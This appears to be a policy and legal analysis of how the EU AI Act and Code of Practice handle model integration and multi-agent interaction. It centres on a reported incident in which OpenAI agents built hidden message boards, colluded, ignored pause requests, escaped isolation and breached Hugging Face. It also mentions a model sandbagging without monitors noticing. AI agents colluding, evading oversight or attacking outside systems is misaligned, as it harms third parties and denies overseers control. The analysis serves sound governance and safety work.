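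The incident is therefore strong evidence about interaction between copies of a model, weaker evidence about interaction between different models from one provider, and no direct evidence about interaction between different companies' models. How far it applies to products is also uncertain, because OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public services have. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's scaffolding and system prompt. That figure is the company's own and covers a single benchmark.

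### Experiments with groups of agents

Controlled experiments can show more clearly than an incident whether a group of agents behaves differently from its individual members. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents chose names from a shared list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and had no information about the wider group.

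The groups settled on a common name without central instruction. They also favoured some names over others, even when the individual agents had shown no such preference at the start. A test of one agent would have missed this bias, because it arose from repeated interaction between agents. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, and found that a minority of these agents could switch the whole group to that name.

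*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the performance of single agents with that of groups organised in four ways. It covered 180 configurations with models from three families, and kept the tools and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, which agents can split into parallel parts, groups with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On tasks that required step-by-step planning, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

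Neither experiment involved hacking or disobedience, and both used older models than those in the incident. But they show that testers cannot work out a group's behaviour by adding up results from single agents. The group's score can be higher or lower than single-agent results suggest, so a provider can't account for group effects by adding a fixed margin to a single agent's score.

### How the Code covers interaction

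Four of the risk sources listed in the Code concern interaction: a propensity for "colluding", a propensity for mis-coordination or conflict, access to other AI models as tools, and interactions with other AI models or systems.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses similar categories but separates mis-coordination from conflict. Its categories depend on whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

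| Category in Hammond and colleagues | Meaning | Entry in the Code | In the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Mis-coordination or conflict | Yes, some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Mis-coordination or conflict | A little, when some agents tried to stop others from moving private data |
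| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people do not want them to | "Colluding" | Yes, this was the main problem |

Separating the categories helps because they have different remedies. Better communication between agents would reduce miscoordination but could make collusion easier. A provider that tested only whether its agents work well together might count the message board as a success.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors that explain how such failures arise. Three of them fit the incident better than the simple label of collusion does. Emergent agency is when a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. Network effects occur when a change spreads through the connections between agents. Multi-agent security concerns attacks that become possible when there are many agents. The Code has no separate entries for these three factors, but its general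 entry on interactions is broad enough to include them.

The entry on access to other AI models is harder to apply here, because OpenAI had not given the agents any such access. A list of OpenAI's intended affordances would have shown isolated agents with no means of communication. To identify the risk, a provider would have to ask which affordances a capable model could create for itself. OpenAI already had some warning, since agents had found ways to communicate during training from May onwards. It believes the behaviour began when models learned to cooperate in approved multi-agent training and then did so in other settings.

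Measure 5.1 of the Code includes techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents" among its examples of mitigations. Samwald and colleagues give three such techniques, and each would have addressed a different part of the incident:

- Model identification lets an agent, or a person reading the logs, know which model sent a message. It could have helped investigators separate GPT-5.6 Sol's activity from Internal Model 1's.
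- Specialised communication protocols could allow only certain senders to give instructions. An agent would then have had a reason to reject a go-ahead from a peer.
- Incident monitoring tools alert people to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

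Protocols and identification help only if agents use the approved channels, and these agents had built their own. Monitoring and stronger isolation are therefore more relevant safeguards against contact like that seen in July. Protocols would be more useful for contact between different companies' products, which is normal and legitimate.

### What a provider can test by itself

A provider can study how its own models interact without outside help. It can start by giving a single agent a scripted message from an imaginary peer and measuring how often the agent accepts an order it should refuse. It can then run many copies with some shared storage and see whether they find one another. Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 copies would show whether the behaviour changes with group size. Adding the provider's other models would show whether a less restrained model can lead a more cautious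 one to misbehave.

The Code requires evaluations to include open-ended testing to identify unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, and it lists simulations among the suggested methods. Both open-ended testing and simulations are well suited to testing groups of AI agents.

Rare behaviour is hard to catch in tests. If one agent in 10,000 sets up a message board, a test with 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a test with 30,000 would have about a 95% chance. Joining an existing board seems to have been much more common than setting one up, since more than 50 agents found the main board within a few hours of its first message. A tester could therefore use far fewer agents by setting up a board in advance and studying what happens next.

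OpenAI admits that its agents do not judge carefully enough whom they collaborate with, and it is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Tests with its own models could show whether the training works between copies of the same model, but models from other companies may phrase requests differently or use other tactics.

To study how its model interacts with other companies' models, the provider needs access to them. It could buy access through an API, download open models, or have its own model imitate a competitor's agent. None of these fully replaces cooperation from the competitor, because the provider usually can't see the competitor's hidden reasoning, test its unreleased models or switch off its safeguards. The provider also doesn't know how the competitor's customers have configured their agents.

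The number of combinations also grows quickly. If ten companies each offered three models, there would be 435 possible pairs, 405 of which would combine models from different companies. Groups of three or more would add thousands. Providers could not test them all each time a model was updated, so they would have to choose common combinations or those with the most serious possible consequences.

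A shared test environment could avoid much of this duplication. Companies could connect their models to a common simulation without revealing the weights, and an independent body could study the results. In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but the Code does not set up a shared test environment. The AI Office has invited bids for technical assistance that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

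### Applying the serious-incident rules

Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the serious-incident reports that Article 55 requires. The deadlines depend on the harm and run from the day a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
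| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline also applies if a signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The intrusion at Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day, so the five-day reporting period would have ended on 25 July. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public. OpenAI therefore probably reported in time, if its briefing contained what the Code requires of an initial report, including the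 dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response.

OpenAI could have questioned whether the Code's deadline applied. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to one of several listed harms, which do not include cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition takes precedence over the Code. A breach could still qualify if it seriously harmed property or violated people's data protection rights. The Code's drafters clearly expected some breaches to count, since they gave them a separate deadline, but the wording is open to dispute when an attack causes little lasting damage.

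#### When a company becomes aware

The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has more time to report. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. These observations came weeks before the attack, so they could not have started the deadline for reporting it, but they were early signs of the behaviour behind it.

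Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that, after the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems. Under the Code, the reporting period for such cases starts only when the company discovers them.

#### Reconstructing the causes

Until an incident is resolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of the resolution, it must send a final report that traces the causes back to the model's inputs.

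In the Hugging Face incident, an agent's input was often another agent's output rather than a user's message, as is usual with a single chatbot, so a full explanation has to trace thousands of exchanges. Some of this evidence can be lost by accident. When OpenAI rebuilt an affected service for security reasons in early July, it also cleared an earlier message board. The Code's recitals warn of this problem, and signatories agree to keep track of relevant information before an incident happens.

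The causes matter for other models too. An incident with a similar model can be grounds for updating a Model Report, so OpenAI may have had to revisit its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the Act did not cover Internal Model 1. A competitor with a comparable model could have to do the same, because Measure 7.6 is not limited to a signatory's own incidents. Under Measure 1.3, such events can also be grounds for reviewing a signatory's whole Safety and Security Framework.

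### What the Commission did

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about six weeks after the attack. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, noted that the requests followed several high-profile hacking incidents.

The published evidence does not show that the requests were a response to those incidents. The safety questions concerned ordinary duties under the Code, and the questions about training content were unrelated to hacking. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* connects the safety questions with the recent global debate about AI safety in its account of a meeting with Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. The incidents may have contributed to that debate, but that would be a much weaker link than a direct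 response.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident can do little in such cases.

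#### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. Those who think it does not can rely on Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release. On this view, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, and the agents' escape did not turn the test into a commercial release.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different answer from a Commission official. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense as policy, because an agent's attack harms its victims just as much when the agent is being tested. The Act's text supports this less well, because a company that loses control of a model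 is not supplying it to anyone and so has not placed it on the market.

Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act, so the Commission might try to argue that the incident counts as such testing. But the Act defines this testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, because OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face.

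The Commission has a stronger argument if it can base the case on a model already on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, Article 55 also covered the systemic risks from its development and internal testing. This argument is weakened because GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only a small part of the activity. The argument would be much stronger if Internal Model 1 came from the same pre-training run, so the answer to the Commission's question about which models were involved may determine whether it has a case.

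The date of the attack is another obstacle, because the Commission could not enforce model providers' duties until 2 August 2026. It can ask about events in July to learn how a company manages risks today, but a fine for conduct that ended before that date would be easier to challenge than one for a continuing failure.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would fit the wording of Article 55 better than one based on the escape alone. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter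 sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates those replies to 24 November.

An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 would govern formal proceedings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the companies' access to the file and their written observations on preliminary findings. It also covers how providers must give the Commission access to a model for evaluation and how the Commission selects independent experts. The Commission could therefore run its own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, but its power to demand access to Internal Model 1 would again depend on whether the AI Act covers that model.

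## What developers' published reports assess

The AI Office can ask OpenAI how it assesses groups of agents, but outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes. Developers mainly publish safety frameworks, which contain their rules for managing risk, and system cards, which report on the testing of a particular model. Five questions help to show how far these documents deal with deployment:

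- Does the developer use the number of users when it estimates risk?
- Does it test the model with the tools and scaffolding of its own products?
- Does it consider products that other companies build on the model?
- Does it test how the model behaves among copies of itself and other models?
- Does it make a new assessment when any of these things changes?

### What signatories have to publish

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their Safety and Security Framework and their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the mitigations at a high level. The signatory may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer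 compared with one already assessed.

The AI Office gets the whole Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Samwald and colleagues specify that the report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A public summary does not have to include the samples or all of the results.

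If a public document doesn't mention an assessment, the developer may still have made it and then removed the passage or decided that publication was unnecessary. A published statement is more informative, although a promise to run a test is weaker evidence than a result.

### OpenAI's promises and its reported practice

OpenAI has published both rules and test results, so outsiders can compare them. Its undated *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework under the Code and also serves as its framework under California's Senate Bill 53. It names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and assigns oversight of the risks to that company's board.

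OpenAI also has an older policy, which sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. Version 2 of that policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September and updated until 29 September, reports test results for one model. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes how it has worked since the Hugging Face incident.

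| Question | What OpenAI promises in its governance framework | What OpenAI reports doing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | No user numbers, but it considers the "scale and probability of harm" | Scores Astra on hard cases that are "not representative of average production traffic" |
| Its own tools and scaffolding | Treats a single round of capability testing as a "lower-bound" | Ran a simulation with "more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks" and tested chats with plugins |
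| Other companies' products | Mentions only "integrations into OpenAI's systems" | Monitors "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment |
| Copies and other models | No mention | Has "teams of our strongest models" try to contact agents they should be isolated from |
| New assessment after a change | Updates the Model Report if new uses or integrations "materially increase risk" | Added an appendix on "dots", a new agent product, to Astra's system card |

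In the last column, the entry on teams of models comes from the November post and the others come from the system card. All are OpenAI's claims about itself.

### The number of users

In its governance framework, OpenAI defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm. The definition includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That example fits a cyberattack much better than it fits the many separate, smaller harms of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

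OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is narrower still. The company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A bias that slowly shifts opinion across millions of conversations would probably fail the last test. OpenAI handles persuasion outside this framework, through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

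The Code requires signatories always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers for each. In its public summary, OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and considers monitoring after release a better remedy than evaluations before it.

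One reason for this view is that an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and repetition, which a tester can't easily reproduce before launch. But the Code requires both an assessment before release and monitoring afterwards. OpenAI's full framework could contain a manipulation tier that the summary omits, though the company writes that it currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three risks. Of the four risks, manipulation probably depends most on how many people use a model.

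Published test scores don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI built the "Production Benchmarks" in Astra's system card from real conversations that its existing models had not yet handled ideally, so a model that failed 5% of these cases would not necessarily fail in 5% of all conversations. Multiplying the benchmark failure rate by ChatGPT's user numbers would therefore not give a valid estimate of harm. OpenAI continues to monitor the same categories after launch, which could in principle provide a failure rate for ordinary traffic.

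### Tools and scaffolding

OpenAI tests Astra with some of the tools its users have. In simulated Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested it in realistic browsing and office environments, looking for actions such as making unauthorised transactions, causing data loss and getting around controls. In the tests with plugins, graders looked at what the model did as well as its final answer.

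Other tests in the system card deliberately leave out parts of the product. The jailbreak tests use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and they target the model without the extra filters that protect ChatGPT. This is sensible for measuring the model, since an attacker may get past the filters, but it doesn't measure how safe the finished product is.

The results also depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra sometimes recognises evaluations, and that a lack of observed failures does not establish that it is reliable in every setting. When testers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. More realistic scaffolding reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

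OpenAI's promise in its governance framework is weaker than these tests. The company treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better scaffolding may bring out more later. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest this is wise. But the Code expects a company to test a model in the scaffolding of its own products, and a company could keep OpenAI's promise without ever doing so.

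### Products built by other companies

Under the Code, a material change in a model's "integrations into AI systems" can be grounds for a new Model Report. OpenAI's summary narrows this phrase to "integrations into OpenAI's systems". Read literally, the narrower wording covers a new feature in ChatGPT but not a recruitment agent that another company builds on the same model. However, OpenAI gives the phrase only as an example, so it may also count integrations into other companies' products.

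OpenAI reports that its misalignment monitor covers all tool use in Astra's external deployment, which should include many API customers' agents. But OpenAI can't learn from the monitor before launch which tools customers will connect, or what happens to the people affected by the agents' decisions.

The system card also gives downstream providers a useful figure that Annex XII doesn't require. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, where the malicious instruction sits in a web page or document, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. The recruitment tool in the earlier example, with a failure rate of 0.5%, leaked files about ten times a year. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, it would leak them about four times a year. The real number could be higher or lower, because the test attacks came from OpenAI's own automated attacker.

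### Copies and other models

The tiers for loss of control in OpenAI's governance framework describe what a single model can do, such as inserting hidden flaws into software or evading a monitor. The framework does not mention interaction between models, and it applies to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

Yet contact between agents is an ordinary part of OpenAI's products. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) describes an "ultra mode" in which GPT-5.6 uses subagents to handle parts of a complex task. OpenAI also turns on multi-agent features in a fraction of its training and evaluation runs, letting agents delegate work to one another and communicate.

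The testing of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why results from a single agent may not be enough. When OpenAI began a limited release in June 2026, it reported that Sol could find security flaws and parts of an exploit but could not carry out a complete cyberattack on its own. According to Help Net Security, the security company Irregular also found that the model struggled with complete attacks and well-defended targets. About two weeks later, in July, agents running on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The tests had measured what Sol could do alone, but a different model carried out most of the attack, so Sol's involvement doesn't show that the tests were wrong.

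OpenAI has since begun to test contact between agents. Its November post describes continuous exercises in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. These exercises closely resemble the Hugging Face incident. They test whether the isolation holds, but not whether one agent will accept a bad instruction from another once they are in contact. They also involve only OpenAI's own models, so they provide no evidence about contact with a competitor's agent.

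### When a change leads to a new assessment

The wording of OpenAI's public summary differs from the Code on several points that matter for deployment.

| Event | The Code | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Further training changes the model's capabilities | Possible grounds for an update if the change is material | The same |
| The model gets new tools or more inference compute | Named as examples of a material change | Not named |
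| The model's use or integration changes | Covers any AI system, if the change is material | Covers OpenAI's own systems, if risk materially increases |
| Six months pass | Send the AI Office an updated report on the most capable models | Decide whether an update is necessary |
| Exception to the six-month rule | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
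| Lighter evaluations | Part of continuous assessment, at set trigger points | "From time to time", at trigger points |

The exception to the six-month rule has the clearest practical effect. If OpenAI connects an existing model to a new tool without training it further, the model's affordances change, so the exception no longer applies under the Code. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could argue that the model's capabilities are unchanged and skip the update. The AI Office could reject that argument, since a signatory that relies on the Code has to follow the Code's text rather than its own paraphrase. The differences may also be due to loose drafting, and the unpublished framework may be closer to the Code's text.

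OpenAI's reported practice looks stricter than its summary. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations that could block its use, then go through a period of restricted access, before OpenAI's staff could widely use it as a coding agent. These reviews depend on who can use a model and what it can access, as well as on its test scores.

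On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about dots, always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI therefore treated a new product as worth documenting publicly even though the model already existed. The change log doesn't show whether the company repeated its risk assessment before launching dots. The system card is also separate from the Model Report, so the AI Office may have received more information, or received it earlier.

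### METR's sample framework

METR, one of the organisations behind the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for companies that want to follow the Code. The draft takes the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. METR updated it in August and November 2025 and put it in the public domain, so any company can copy it.

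The November version has a key showing which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which come from California's Senate Bill 53, and which METR added. This helps because the Code requires only a "high-level description" of a signatory's measures. METR interprets that as a description of how the signatory will meet Commitments 2 to 6, which range from identifying risks to securing the model.

METR's sample gives fuller answers to several of the five questions than OpenAI's summary does:

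- **Users and interaction.** When the imaginary developer chooses which additional risks to analyse, the affordances it considers include the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. These appear in a list, without a method for measuring them.
- **New tools.** The developer runs lighter evaluations before it gives the model new tools, opens it to new teams or uses it for significant internal operations. It also runs them after each phase of post-training and each doubling of effective compute.
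- **Material changes.** The developer repeats the full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances change materially.
- **Other companies' products.** If a model could sabotage important work, the developer cooperates with customers who plan to use it in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure. METR suggests that they could develop and attack-test control mechanisms together.

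METR's sample also shows how a developer could make a risk tier measurable. Its example for cyberattacks is a model that succeeds half the time at offensive tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. OpenAI's highest cyber tier describes a tool-augmented model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Both tiers are demanding, but testers would more easily agree on whether a model had reached METR's.

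METR's sample framework is not evidence of what any company does. METR leaves gaps for the developer to fill, including the justification for the trigger points, and warns that the sample may not fully comply with the Code. It does not consider the sample state of the art or believe that it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. Since the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, a company that adopted the sample unchanged would not meet that requirement by METR's assessment.

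### Other developers and independent studies

OpenAI's answers can't be assumed to apply to other signatories. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several companies' frameworks with measures from the Code, including basing release decisions on whether risks are acceptable and assigning responsibility for risk within the company. The frameworks include Anthropic's version 2.2 of 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 of 22 September 2025, xAI's framework of 20 August 2025, and those of OpenAI and Meta. These measures concern internal governance and reveal little about tools, customers' products or contact between agents. The framework versions are also ageing, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

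The most systematic study of the quality of companies' safety commitments is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. But they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept its word.

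In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required at the model's level of cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Because the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, facts about the release alone could not settle whether it had complied.

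Evidence on whether companies keep their promises comes mostly from older, voluntary commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had fulfilled these inconsistently. They did best on showing where content comes from, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. The report also observes that many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their possible real-world effects. Those effects depend largely on how the model is deployed.

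No independent study of adherence to the Code itself seems to have appeared by late 2026. Such a study would be hard to do from public documents alone, because researchers would need to compare a signatory's actions with its Model Reports, which only the AI Office is sure to receive in full.

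## What the cases show about a duty to assess integration and interaction

OpenAI now tests how groups of its agents behave, but the law may not require it to. The rules treat the deployment facts in the seven cases very differently.

| Case | Deployment fact | Main rule | When it counts | Who has the information | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Number of users | Annex XIII of the Act | Designation | DeepSeek and resellers in part, nobody for downloaded copies | Law, but the Commission decides how much weight to give it |
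| GPT-4o update | One fault reaches users through one app | Article 3(65) of the Act | Deciding whether a risk is systemic | OpenAI | Law, with a disputed meaning |
| GPT-6 Astra | Scaffolding and memory | Appendix 3.2 of the Code | Testing | OpenAI | Firm for signatories |
| Chatbot that gains computer control | A new tool | Measure 7.6 of the Code | Before the changed version goes on the market | The provider | Firm for signatories, if the change is material |
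| ChatGPT | The model's behaviour in its provider's own product | Measure 3.5 of the Code | After release | OpenAI | Firm for signatories |
| Recruitment tool | Another company's integration | Measures 7.3 and 10.1 of the Code | Reporting and documentation | Mostly the company that built the tool | Firm for signatories, but Measure 10.1 covers only what they know |
| Hugging Face incident | Contact between agents | Appendix 1.3 of the Code | Identifying risks | OpenAI, because all the agents were its own | A "potential" source of risk that signatories consider |

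The rules tend to be firmest where the provider has the information. OpenAI, for example, knows which scaffolding its own products use and can easily test with it. The rules are weaker for products built by customers, and no developer knows everything its customers build.

The two provisions of the Act in the table concern designation and the definition of systemic risk. The rules on tools, products and other agents all come from the Code, which no company has to sign. A legal duty to assess integration or interaction would therefore have to come from Article 55(1)(b), which binds every provider of a model with systemic risk.

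### The wording of Article 55(1)(b)

The official text, reproduced in *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". These risks may stem from the development, placing on the market or use of the models. The provision does not mention tools, products or other AI systems, so the argument for a duty to assess integration and interaction depends on the words "use" and "sources".

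A provider could argue that "use" only extends the duty in time. On this reading, the provider would have to keep examining its model after release but could examine it in isolation, because other chapters of the Act deal with AI systems. This argument fits the general structure of the Act.

Reading point (b) as covering only the model fits Article 55 less well. Point (a) of the same paragraph already requires providers to evaluate the model, so point (b) would then add little to the assessment. People also mostly use models through products. In its Guidelines, the European Commission quotes recital 97, under which the rules for models also apply "when these models are integrated or form part of an AI system". The quoted sentence is not limited to the provider's own systems.

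The Act's definition of risk supports the same conclusion, because a provider can't estimate the probability or severity of harm without making assumptions about deployment. A model that writes harmful code is more likely to cause a cyberattack if it can also run the code.

The broader reading is therefore better. If a tool, a product or contact with other agents could be a source of a systemic risk, the provider must assess it when assessing that risk. The provider does not have to assess integrations that have no bearing on systemic risk. A recruitment tool that formats its emails badly would be outside the duty, because bad formatting can't contribute to large-scale harm.

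The case for including interaction rests on the word "sources". The provision's use of the plural "models", which could include several models used together, is weak support. The same paragraph refers to "providers" in the plural, so the drafters were probably just describing the whole class. The phrase also covers only models with systemic risk, although an agent may interact with much weaker models as well.

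Article 55 does not specify how much a provider has to find out. The European Commission accepts a combination of ongoing measures and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, as long as they are effective, adequate and proportionate to the risks. A provider can't tell from this how many of its customers' agents it should examine.

### Recital (b) of the Code

In recital (b) of the Code, Samwald and colleagues limit the Safety and Security chapter to providers of models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems". They add that providers' assessment and mitigation should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing power available while the model runs, because these influence the model's effects, for example by making safeguards more or less effective.

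The two statements are compatible because one is about who has duties and the other about what that company has to consider. A brake manufacturer has to consider the weight of the cars its brakes will go into, but it isn't responsible for the whole car. Similarly, the developer in the recruitment example should consider that customers may connect its model to a mailbox, but the software firm remains responsible for its own agent.

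"Reasonably foreseeable" is an objective standard, so a provider can't avoid it by never asking customers what they build. If developers commonly connect similar models to mailboxes, the provider should expect this even if no customer has mentioned it. But nobody could reasonably expect the provider to foresee every unusual combination of tools.

Recital (b) supports a duty to assess integration much better than a duty to assess interaction. A coding product in which one agent directs five others is software that contains the model, so contact among those agents is part of the system architecture. An independent agent that the product connects to on the internet is outside that architecture, and the recital doesn't mention that kind of contact.

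The number of users comes up in a different recital, (g), where signatories recognise that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. If a model has 2 million users and the number doubles every six months, its provider should consider risks that would become serious at 8 million users, which the model would reach in a year.

Signatories only "recognise" these principles in the recitals, whereas they commit to specific actions in the measures. Recital (b) therefore helps interpret unclear commitments, but it can't by itself oblige a company to run a test.

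### How firm the Code's language is

The firmest commitments describe what signatories "will" do. Most of the references to interaction use weaker wording that leaves more room for judgement.

| Wording in the Code | What a signatory has to do | Examples for integration | Examples for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will" | Carry it out | Test the model in its expected context of use | None by name |
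| "will", with a condition | Carry it out if the condition is met | Update the Model Report after a material change in integrations | Update it if an incident between agents undermines the reasons for accepting the risks |
| "take into account" | Consider it before deciding | Monitoring results for the model and similar models | Incidents and near misses that involve agents |
| "potential" sources | Treat it as a possible cause | Users of products that contain the model | Collusion, conflict and contact with other AI systems |
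| "examples are" | Choose suitable methods | Opening access in stages | Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents |
| "recognise" | Read the commitments in this light | Recital (b) | None by name |

Some of the weaker wording is stricter than it looks because Samwald and colleagues define several ordinary words in the glossary. "Appropriate" means suitable *and necessary* for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. "Including" and its grammatical variations introduce a minimum set that signatories may add to.

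The definition of "including" matters for interaction because Appendix 1.3 uses the verb "include" to introduce its lists of risk sources. A signatory can add sources to these lists but can't remove interaction. However, it only has to treat interaction as a *potential* source, and may conclude that interaction does not contribute to a particular risk. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment to show the AI Office on request. Disregarding contact with other agents would presumably be a key decision.

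The Code gives techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents as examples of possible mitigations, and it lists collusion and miscoordination as propensities that are potential sources of risk. A signatory could reasonably decide to evaluate both propensities, but the Code does not require a separate test of either in every case. Some commentators describe it as stricter than that. In the policy brief *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren writes that the Code requires mitigations including these techniques, and that it lists the two propensities as "requiring evaluation". She wrote the brief as a fellow at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and also works on responsible AI at Microsoft.

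### Integration when foreseeable, interaction when it contributes to a risk

The wording suggests different rules for integration and interaction. Signatories must assess integration they know about or can reasonably foresee. They must consider interaction when they identify risks, but need to analyse it further only if it contributes to a systemic risk they have identified.

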